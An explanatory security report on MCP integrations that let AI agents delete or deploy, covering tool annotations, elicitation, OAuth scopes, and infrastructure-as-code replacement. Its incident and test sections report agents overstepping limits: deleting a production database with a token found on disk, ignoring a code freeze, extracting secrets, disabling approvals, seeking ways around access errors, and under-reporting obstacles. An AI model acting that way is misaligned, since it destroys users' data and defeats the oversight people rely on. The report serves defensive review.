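# Security review of third-party integrations that let AI agents delete or deploy

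## How does an AI agent reach an outside service, and what can stop a call?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, often over many steps. One tool might search a mailbox, and another might restart a machine in a data centre. An integration is the software that gives an agent tools for an outside service. Vendors also call it a connector, a plugin or an app. Many integrations only read data, but others let the agent delete things or deploy, which means putting new code or settings into a running system. A wrong call to one of these can destroy a company's records or take its service offline. Before release, a security review examines what an agent could do through such an integration and what would stop an unwanted call.

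Most integrations now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. Its revisions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. When that revision was released, the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate use, since automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly, but a rule in this specification clearly reaches a great many products. The details will keep changing. In November the lead maintainers announced a schedule of two releases a year (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

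### The parties to a call

The agent runs inside a host, the application the user works in, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. An AI company or another software firm writes the host, which runs on the user's computer or on the firm's machines. The host passes the conversation to the model, receives the model's choice of tool and forwards the call.

The server, at the other end of the connection, is the program that offers the tools and carries out the calls. Anyone can write one. Often the company behind the service does, as the design firm Figma and the database platform Supabase do for their own products, but the author may also be the customer's own engineers or a stranger on the internet. A server can run as a process on the user's machine or as a remote service. It calls the outside service, such as a cloud platform, through the same programming interface (API) that ordinary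 scripts use. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, adds the authorization servers that issue credentials, and notes that the trust relationships in one deployment may cross several organisations. Different people may have written the delete tool, the approval dialog and the platform's permission rules without ever speaking to one another.

Under the Model Context Protocol's published architecture, the host creates a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. The specification addresses many of its rules to the client, but because the host creates and controls its clients, those rules in practice bind the host. Only the host holds the full conversation. Each server receives the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. This helps protect privacy, but it also means that a server told to delete something cannot check the conversation to see whether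 the user asked for it.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out unused storage, and the model settles on deleting one storage volume, a virtual disk on a cloud platform. The exchange starts before that decision, when the host sends the server a `tools/list` request and the server answers with a definition of each tool. An imaginary platform's server might publish the following, with field names from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page of the 2026-07-28 specification:

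```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "description": "Permanently delete a storage volume and its data",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "volume_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["volume_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` defines which arguments the tool accepts. A server may omit tools that the caller's credential does not permit from the list it sends, so the list for a model using a read-only credential would not include `delete_volume`.

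The host then places the definitions in the model's context, the body of text the model works from, alongside the user's request and anything else the agent has read. So the description does more than document the tool, because its wording can sway the model's choice. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled": the model may discover and invoke them on its own reading of the situation. When it picks one, it produces a name and arguments, and the host turns these into a `tools/call` request:

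```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_volume",
    "arguments": { "volume_id": "vol-42" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The request includes a `_meta` block because the protocol is now stateless. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to state its protocol version and the host's capabilities, and bars the server from inferring anything from earlier requests. The capability in this example, `elicitation`, means that the host can put a server's question to the user. The request has no field for the user's own words or for an approval that the host has already obtained, so the server cannot tell from the request whether a deletion follows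 from a careful instruction or from a misreading.

If the call travels over HTTP, the method and the tool's name also appear in two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A company can therefore set up a gateway, a checkpoint for its network traffic, that blocks calls to `delete_volume` without reading the message body. But the tool's name doesn't always show what a call will do. If a server has a single tool for running any database query, a harmless read and the deletion of a table both use the same name. A server can also mark arguments for the host to copy into headers, but in the specification's example of a query tool, only the region is marked, and the query stays in the message body.

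When the server receives the call, it must validate the inputs and apply its access controls. It then calls the platform's API with its own credential. The platform checks that credential, deletes the volume and reports success. The server wraps this report in a result whose `resultType` is `"complete"`, and the host passes the result to the model, which continues its task.

If the platform refuses a call, the refusal returns by the same route. The server should return a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, and hosts should pass that explanation to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This is useful when the problem is a badly formatted date, but more awkward when the platform has refused a deletion, because the model receives the refusal in the same form as any other obstacle to its task.

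### What a tool's label is worth

The `annotations` in the definition are the server's own labels for its tool, and four of them describe the tool's behaviour. The meanings and defaults below come from the Model Context Protocol's Python library, whose types follow the specification's schema. The host responses come from a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do when true |
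|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, as opposed to only adding things | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | true | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content |

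Missing annotations default to the most cautious value. A tool with no annotations is therefore treated as modifying its environment, perhaps destructively, as unsafe to repeat and as interacting with the open world. The definition of `delete_volume` above omits `openWorldHint`, so a host should take it as true.

However, the message itself does not include these cautious values. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its C# library, gives a missing hint the value null and states what clients "should assume" in that case. The cautious values therefore apply only if the host's developer programmed them in. According to the March post, many servers ship without annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they honour the defaults.

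In the schema, "destructive" means the opposite of "additive", whether or not the change can be reversed. A tool that moves a volume to a recycle bin for thirty days and one that erases it immediately can both be accurately marked `destructiveHint: true`, although a reviewer would treat them very differently.

The larger problem is that each server writes its own labels, so a server can declare `readOnlyHint: true` and still delete files. The maintainers recognized this when they first discussed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and states that clients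 "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". A comment in the schema adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server. Each host decides which servers to trust, and the March post acknowledges that most hosts treat installation as sufficient evidence.

Behaviour annotations add nothing to safety when the server is untrusted. `destructiveHint` defaults to true, so the host should already treat a tool as destructive before the server labels it that way. Only reassuring labels could change the host's behaviour, and those are the ones a dishonest or careless author would get wrong. Annotations are useful when the server is trusted. For example, a company that runs its own servers can let read-only tools run without approval and require approval for the rest.

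Defenders of annotations reasonably argue that a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call, can weigh these hints against other evidence and tolerate some false ones. The March post accepts this use but distinguishes a hint from a contract. If safety depends on an annotation being true, the guarantee has to come from the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Five proposals for new annotations or related capabilities were open at that time, but none would make a server's statements about itself enforceable. The Model Context Protocol community formed an interest group to consider the proposals, which makes recommendations only.

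### A question sent back as a result

A server can also send the user a structured question through the host before it acts. The protocol calls this elicitation. Before the current revision, the server sent the host a separate request in the middle of a call, which required a connection that stayed open. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* list, the server now responds to the original call with a result indicating that it needs an answer first, and the host calls again with the answer attached.

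For the volume, the server's reply to request 7 could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete vol-42 and all its data?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
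            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "opaque-token"
  }
}
```

Request 7 has ended and the volume still exists. The host shows the user the question. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the host to make clear which server sent the question and to let the user decline or cancel. The host then sends the same `tools/call` again under a new `id`, with the user's answer in `inputResponses` and the `requestState` string unchanged. The answer has an `action` of `accept`, `decline` or `cancel`. `accept` means only that the user submitted the form, so a server that uses a yes-or-no box, as this one does, must also check the value of `confirm`. Forms may also specify default values, which hosts should fill in beforehand, so a delete form may appear with its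 box already ticked, though this is unwise.

One benefit of this arrangement is that nothing happens if the user doesn't respond, because the host never retries the call. Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomed the change in the release announcement because his company's server keeps no state between calls and previously could not easily ask questions. He gave "a query that would delete data" as an example of when the server might ask for confirmation.

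Elicitation also has limits, most obviously that the host must support it. A server must not send an elicitation to a host that has not declared the capability. If the server needs the answer to process the call, it must return an error, so the deletion fails closed and does not go ahead without the required confirmation. But the specification does not list which operations need confirmation. A server author who treats the question as optional can skip it when the host lacks support, so the call fails open and the volume is deleted without confirmation.

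An `accept` also doesn't prove that a person answered. *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide for the Model Context Protocol's Python library, shows host code that answers the server's question with a fixed value and no human involved. This is reasonable in an example or a test, but the server receives the same message whether or not a person answered. If the host's developer supplies no code to handle questions, the library makes the call fail. An approval step makes a call wait until a person allows it, so elicitation provides one only if the host shows the question to a person. A `confirm: true` argument in the tool's ordinary input schema is even weaker, because the model fills in the arguments itself.

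The retry repeats the whole call, including its arguments, so the server needs some assurance that the user's approval was for this volume. The `requestState` string is meant to provide it. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the returned string as if an attacker controlled it, and to protect its integrity wherever it affects authorization or business logic. Servers should also bind it to the user, a short lifetime and a digest of the original request. Even then, the same approval may work twice within its lifetime unless the server keeps its own record. The Python library's standard server class does the binding automatically, with a default lifetime of 600 seconds. Its low-level class does none of it until the developer adds a line of code, so a reviewer needs to know which class a server uses.

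Elicitation has a second mode, in which the server sends the user to a web page and the answer never passes through the host. Under the specification, this mode is for passwords, payments and other sensitive interactions. A platform could use it to have the user log in to the platform's own site and confirm a deletion there. The host's `accept` would then mean only that the user agreed to open the page, and host code could not supply the confirmation.

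### What OAuth settles and what it leaves open

Authorization determines whether the server accepts the host's requests. MCP uses OAuth for this, a standard that lets a user allow an application to act on an account without sharing the password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page describes the sequence. A host that calls a protected server without a credential gets a 401 response, which points it to an authorization server. The user signs in there through a browser and consents. The host then receives an access token and attaches it to every later request. The token is valid for only one MCP server, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other.

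Each token has a scope, the set of operations and resources it permits. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes an assistant with read access to a company's file store. If it tries to delete a file, the server returns a 403 with the error `insufficient_scope` and the name of the required scope. The host can then start a "step-up", a new round of authorization for the wider permission. Under the specification, the host requests the old scopes along with the new one to keep the access already granted, so permissions accumulate. A user who agrees to one deletion may leave the agent with a token that allows more deletions later, because the step-up sequence includes no step for giving the scope back.

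OAuth can establish who a call is made for and what that caller may do, but it is optional in MCP. The OAuth rules apply to servers reached over HTTP. A local server should take its credentials from its environment, and in practice these are often a key that somebody saved on the machine. In that case, no consent screen appears, and the scope is whatever the key allows.

A remote deletion also involves two credentials, and only one of them is visible to the host. The host uses its token to access the MCP server. The server must not pass that token on to the platform, so it has to use another credential there. If that second credential can delete everything in the account, the narrow scope of the host's token protects the account only to the extent that the server's code enforces it.

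OAuth does not establish whether anyone wanted a particular deletion. Dissanayaka writes that a valid grant "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it". She observes that the user consents once, when granting access, while the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured.

Prompt injection can cause an unwanted call. Somebody plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry, and the agent follows them. This works because language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions embedded in the material they are processing. The resulting call carries the user's real token and stays within its scope, so checking credentials will not catch it. Annotations do not make the model more resistant to injection. The March post on annotations adds that the danger depends on which tools share a session,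 because the tool that reads the planted text and the tool that does the damage can come from different servers, each harmless alone.

### Four places to stop a destructive call

The host's prompt is the first point at which a call can be stopped. Before forwarding `delete_volume`, the host can show the user the tool and its arguments and wait for a response. The Model Context Protocol's statement of principles requires that users explicitly consent to all operations and understand them. Its detailed rules state only that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and in technical standards "should" permits exceptions where "must" does not. Practice varies considerably among hosts. The host has the conversation, which is useful for checking whether the deletion fits it. But its only information about the tool comes from the server's definition, so it is poorly suited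 to assessing what the deletion would destroy, and `vol-42` may mean nothing to the person reading the dialog.

By contrast, the server can query the platform before asking for confirmation, so its question can state that the volume holds 800 gigabytes and that a running database is using it. The question can't include the agent's reason for deleting the volume. Both checks depend on a person reading before clicking. Neither helps if the host answers automatically, and the server's check exists only if the server's author wrote it.

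A credential's scope can stop a call without anyone reviewing it. If the server's credential on the platform does not include deletion, the platform refuses the call, regardless of what prompted the model to make it. A gateway that blocks a tool by name also applies a rule set in advance. Cloud platforms offer detailed permission rules for this. However, an agent whose job includes deleting old volumes must have permission to delete volumes, and a scope that covers the volumes it should delete usually covers some it should not.

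The last safeguard is a delay or undo built into the platform. Some services wait a set period before a deletion takes effect. Others offer soft delete, which lets the owner reverse a deletion for a set time. This is the only one of the four safeguards that still helps when the user approved the call by mistake and the credential allowed it. However, someone has to notice the mistake before the period ends, and restoring the data does not undo any downtime its loss caused.

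An agent can also reach a service without MCP. Many hosts give it a command line, where it can run the platform's own administration program, or let it write code that calls the API directly. There is then no MCP server to ask for confirmation, and the host has no `delete_volume` definition to attach a prompt to. The host may still ask before running shell commands in general, but it shows the user only a line of text without annotations, perhaps one among dozens in a script. If the user has allowed such commands in advance, the only remaining safeguards are the limits on whatever credential the agent finds on that machine and the platform's delay or undo, if it has one.

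## Why do AI agents delete things nobody asked them to delete?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Using a credential it had found on the machine, the agent sent one request directly to the API of Railway, the cloud platform that hosted the database, without going through an MCP server. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and there is no sign that anyone had planted instructions for the agent to follow. The case is unusually well documented because PocketOS and Railway both published accounts, although they disagree about the backups and about whether Railway offered a safer credential.

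### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted his side of the story on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that a company keeps for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch (roughly, a key or password that did not work). It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.

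It needed a token for that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that point to its services, through Railway's command-line program. The token also gave access to the rest of Railway's API, including the `volumeDelete` operation. Crane writes that Railway's token-creation page showed no warning of this, and that the company would never have kept the token if it had known. The agent sent its request from the command line, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The production data disappeared in nine seconds, by Crane's count.

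The backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some recent customers who were missing from the restored database. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

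Railway recovered the database and the customer was running again with all its data, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane also said he had the data back, according to the television station 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

### What each side can vouch for

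Abdelwahab confirmed most of the technical details. An agent had found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete` on a production volume. The token had account scope, the broadest that Railway issues, and the API ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. These points are reliable because Railway could check them against its own records and none of them made the company look good.

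The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them inside the volume they were meant to protect, and he quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer configures backups. The recovery shows that a copy survived, though Abdelwahab does not specify which one Railway used. On the Saturday, PocketOS could not reach any recent copy, and Railway could not promise one.

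They also disagree about tokens. Crane called every Railway token "effectively root", or all-powerful, and complained that customers could not restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope had existed. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and a customer can limit a project token to one environment. It also offers OAuth for outside applications. A token limited to staging should have stopped this call. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the ordinary tokens differ in how much of an account they cover, and none of them allows domain changes while forbidding volume deletion. A customer who wanted a token just for managing production domains would apparently still have created one that could delete production volumes.

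The agent's reasons are much less certain, because the evidence for them is largely what the agent wrote afterwards. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it blamed itself over several paragraphs, saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and had "violated every principle" it was given. This is weak evidence because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a new text to fit the conversation and the question, and has no dependable record of what produced the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to be skeptical of such self-reported details.

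One of the rules that the agent confessed to breaking, as the agent quoted it, forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it. The spirit of the rule plainly did, as the agent argued in its confession, but the agent accepted blame so readily that the confession is a poor guide to what went wrong. Abdelwahab repeats that the agent had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway received only the API request, so he was presumably relying on Crane for this.

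Crane argues that Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands failed. He also does not say whether he had allowed the agent to run shell commands without asking. If he had, the host's approval step did not apply, and Cursor failed in a different way from the one he describes.

### Why the tool list would have looked clean

A security review that examined only the agent's MCP tools would have missed this deletion. According to Crane, Railway had promoted its own MCP server the day before. A reviewer could have read every tool definition and annotation on that server and tested every confirmation question without learning that a token for managing domains was in an unrelated file. The agent needed only a command line and a network connection to use the token.

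Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, seems to have been surprised by the same gap. He told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how a model behaves. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own assistant, which holds back destructive operations until the user has reviewed them. If those are the tests Cooper meant, they did not cover another company's agent calling the API directly with a valid token.

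### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that owners could change their minds, but Railway's API did not. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that the API now also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. According to a reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the grace period had existed for some time, but the operation that the agent called had bypassed it. Abdelwahab says that Railway now delays the deletion of the backups as well.

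The difference between the two routes was probably deliberate at first. Railway's API served deployment scripts and automated pipelines, which need an operation to run when they call it. A confirmation prompt would break many of these scripts, and an agent that can send the first request can often answer the prompt too. Soft delete avoids both problems, but the service stays down until somebody notices and restores the volume. PocketOS noticed within ten minutes. Abdelwahab's assurance that "this issue can't happen moving forward" therefore holds for the permanent loss of a volume, but much less for an outage that leaves a business without its bookings on a Saturday.

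Railway did less about tokens, and none of the three headline changes in the changelog concerned API tokens. Abdelwahab admitted that the easiest path through the token page gave more access than the work required, and he promised to revisit the page so that customers can see what each kind of token allows. Clearer labels would help people choose, but they would not create a token limited to domains. Another participant in the forum thread asked for scoped keys. Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and wrote that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". That can be true only of what the agent does through the server, because an agent that also has a command line can still use an old account token stored on the disk.

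### Replit and other reports

The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs a user's software. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing the agent when it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live system (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin said he had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to that system. The agent later wrote that it had run unauthorized commands, "panicked" at empty query results and ignored an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

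The report of the freeze comes from Lemkin's posts. The claim that the agent panicked comes from the agent itself, so it is about as trustworthy as the PocketOS confession. The PocketOS agent had general rules but no instruction about that volume, whereas the Replit agent, if Lemkin is right, had been directly prohibited from doing exactly what it did. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to the database, so it worked only as a request to the model.

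Evidence for other cases is thinner. Crane lists several complaints about Cursor, including one about an agent that deleted files in December 2025 after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". He writes that a Cursor employee attributed the deletion to a critical bug in the mode meant to keep the agent from making changes. Crane compiled the list while building a case against Cursor. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes GPT-5.6 deleting a virtual machine that the user had not named. It also describes the model searching hidden credential caches and copying access tokens between machines to restart a job. These accounts are also second-hand, although OpenAI has acknowledged the general tendency.

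The most detailed recent examples come from tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI took its own staff's past coding tasks and had the new model continue them with simulated tools. In one, the user wanted to know why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and the model extracted the service's secret token from its settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the user wanted a recurring helper to fix failing code checks, and the model enabled every available action across its connections and turned off approval for each action. OpenAI could read the full record, including the model's reasoning, while Crane and Lemkin could not offer as complete a record. However, no real data was at risk, and the simulation may have affected what the model did.

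### What developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which report how they tested a model. Some of these tests bear directly on unwanted deletion.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a test in which the model has to finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data, which testers have placed in the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5, while the smallest, Luna, scored 0.73. An agent that did nothing would score perfectly on this measure, so a second score that also requires a correct result is more informative. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on it. OpenAI had run earlier models with extra prompting that urged caution and trained GPT-5.6 to work without it, which may account for some of the drop in avoidance. But the card also reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's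 intent more often than GPT-5.5, though the rates remained low.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports a wider set of tests. One group puts the model in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, and counts harmful outcomes. OpenAI ran these with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Two further tests begin just after the model has been blocked. In one, the block comes from Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the other, it comes from the environment, such as an access-denied error. The last row below comes from the replayed staff tasks, where severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without approval.

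| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Workplace tasks, with confirmation policy | Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Workplace tasks, with confirmation policy | Service disruption | 1.0% | 0.3% |
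| After a refusal by Auto-review | Retrying or bypassing | 5% | 0% |
| After a warning or access error | Seeking a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| 54,218 replayed staff tasks | Flag at severity 3 or higher | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The confirmation policy eliminated the destructive actions that Sol took without it. It did not visibly reduce service disruptions, which increased slightly, though the numbers are small. A policy can make a model request confirmation before it deletes something, but it is less clear how it would help when the model fails to predict that an action will take a service down.

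The test with warnings and access errors most closely resembles the PocketOS incident, which also started when a credential did not work. Astra still looked for a way around the restriction in about one run in five. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that it ran them without the controls that surround a deployed model. It also warns that a zero in one test does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. On the replayed tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags, or roughly one per 1,600 tasks, and a large company's agents could complete 1,600 tasks in a day. Most kinds of flag became rarer, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, the step that turned a staging problem into the loss of PocketOS's production data.

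Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. With those cases excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the successor models. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This change is unwelcome for accidental deletions, because a report of a failed credential would alert the user before the agent improvised, or at least soon after. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of such cards, argues that matching the earlier scores means falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and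 the challenges harder.

Anthropic's figures are harder to compare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from tests set in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.6, the model that PocketOS used, had a destructive rate of 40–48%, and Mythos Preview had one of 18–25%. These were "prefill" tests, in which testers write the beginning of the model's output and watch how it continues. They probably reveal more about whether a model will abandon a bad course than about how often it starts one. The rates are therefore not estimates of how likely Opus 4.6 is to delete a customer's database in normal use. The summary also reports that Anthropic's monitoring found circumvention of restrictions in under 0.01% of completions.

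In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes still takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". It added that studies of the model's internal activity indicate that the model is aware it is overstepping when it does so.

### Model, permissions or platform

People who write about these incidents tend to blame somebody else's product. Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model for later. Railway acknowledged its own gaps but focused on how agents differ from the engineers its API was built for. Madden (2026) calls such cases failures of tools rather than of agents in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools. All of them have an interest in where the blame falls, but each identifies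 a real cause.

The case against the model is that it should have stopped at the mismatch and reported it. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness combined with a permissive reading of instructions, where the model treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI traces GPT-5.6's overreach to persistence, which grows when a prompt stresses it. Experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in the GPT-6 Astra card, fit the permissive-reading explanation. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

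Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but the Replit case suggests that agents do not always follow them. The remedy also depends on whether the agent misunderstands the situation or understands it and carries on. Abdelwahab thinks that agents often lack a correct picture of which environment is production, and the PocketOS confession supports this, though it may be weak evidence. Better information, such as a volume name that makes the volume's purpose obvious, could help prevent that kind of mistake. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 suggests a different failure, in which the model already registers an action as transgressive, so a label would help less. The two findings concern different models and may both be right. Asking for permission is not a complete remedy either. In the UK AISI exercises, Astra often asked the user first (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving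 only automated messages (27%).

One explanation is that agents have more access than their users intended. PocketOS's token was made for managing web addresses, but it could also erase disks. Few people would expect that, and Railway conceded that its page steered users towards the broadest access. One can fairly object that PocketOS had no grounds for assuming the token was limited, since the page offered no choice of scope. But there was a separate problem, which is that the token was saved in a file the agent could read. An agent that can read a machine's files can in effect use every token saved there, whatever its owner made it for.

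Those who blame the platform want limits that do not depend on the model's judgment. Crane asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens restricted by operation, backups stored away from the original data, and published recovery times. He calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", and the tests above support that description. Confirmations are the hardest of these to adopt because they would also stop the unattended scripts for which Railway built its API. Some platforms may accept that drawback for production volumes only.

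At PocketOS, changing any one of the three would have changed the outcome. If the model had reported the mismatch, nothing would have been deleted. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused the call. With soft delete in the API, Crane could have restored the volume on Friday afternoon, after a short outage. A reviewer can confirm the token's scope and the undo period before release, but the best available evidence about the model's behavior is a failure rate from someone else's test.

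## Why can a deployment be as destructive as a deletion?

PocketOS lost its database to an operation with an obviously destructive name, `volumeDelete`. A tool called `deploy` or `update` can also destroy a database, although the person who approves the call may expect it only to add or improve something. A deployment can replace infrastructure (machines, networks and databases) as well as code and settings, and replacing a database can delete the data in the old one.

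### A file that describes the system

Many engineers use infrastructure as code instead of setting up cloud resources by hand. They write a file that describes the resources they want, and a tool such as Terraform, Pulumi or Amazon Web Services (AWS) CloudFormation compares that description with what already exists. The tool then works out what to create, change or delete, even though the file contains no commands to create or delete anything.

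This way of working suits agents, which are good at editing text files, and a person can read the edit before it takes effect. But the edit shows only how the description changed. AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources* explains how CloudFormation, which manages resources in groups called stacks, applies the change. CloudFormation compares the submitted file (the template) with the stack's current one and updates each changed resource without interruption, with some interruption, or by replacement. To replace a resource, CloudFormation usually creates a new one, points everything that depends on the old one to the new one, and then deletes the old one.

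The outcome depends on which property changed. The examples below come from AWS's reference page for database instances in RDS, its managed database service.

| Property | What it controls | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| `DBInstanceClass` | Computing power and memory | Some interruption |
| `StorageEncrypted` | Whether the storage is encrypted | Replacement |
| `DBInstanceIdentifier` | The instance's name | Replacement |
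| `PubliclyAccessible` | Whether the instance faces the internet | No interruption |
| `DeletionProtection` | Whether anyone can delete the instance | No interruption |

These categories measure how much a change disrupts the resource, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. For example, the mildest category includes both exposing a private database to the internet and turning off its deletion protection.

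### One added line

Suppose a security audit finds that a shop's order database is unencrypted, which is the default on RDS, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The agent adds one line to the template:

```diff
  OrdersDatabase:
    Type: AWS::RDS::DBInstance
    Properties:
      Engine: postgres
      DBInstanceClass: db.m5.large
      AllocatedStorage: "100"
      MasterUsername: shopadmin
      ManageMasterUserPassword: true
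+     StorageEncrypted: true
```

The edit is correct and does what the audit asked for. A preview would list the database as a replacement. If the deployment goes ahead, the following happens:

1. CloudFormation creates a second, encrypted instance. It is empty, because the template names no snapshot (a saved copy of a database) to fill it from.
2. It points the resources that depend on the database to the new instance.
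3. It deletes the old instance and all its automated snapshots.

Manual snapshots survive, but AWS warns that without one, "you lose the data". The deployment still succeeds, so an agent that checks only its status would report the encryption task as done.

In AWS CloudFormation, an update that replaces a database can lose more data than deleting the whole stack. When someone deletes a stack containing a standalone RDS instance, CloudFormation saves a snapshot by default. A separate setting controls what happens to the old instance when an update replaces it, and AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* gives the default as deletion. A team that has tested deleting a stack could therefore wrongly assume that an update would also save a snapshot.

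Giving the instance a fixed name in the template offers some accidental protection, because CloudFormation then refuses any update that requires replacement. However, AWS advises anyone who must replace the resource to specify a new name, and an agent trying to get past the error could easily do that. According to the AWS help site re:Post, renaming such a resource replaces it and can cause data loss without a proper backup.

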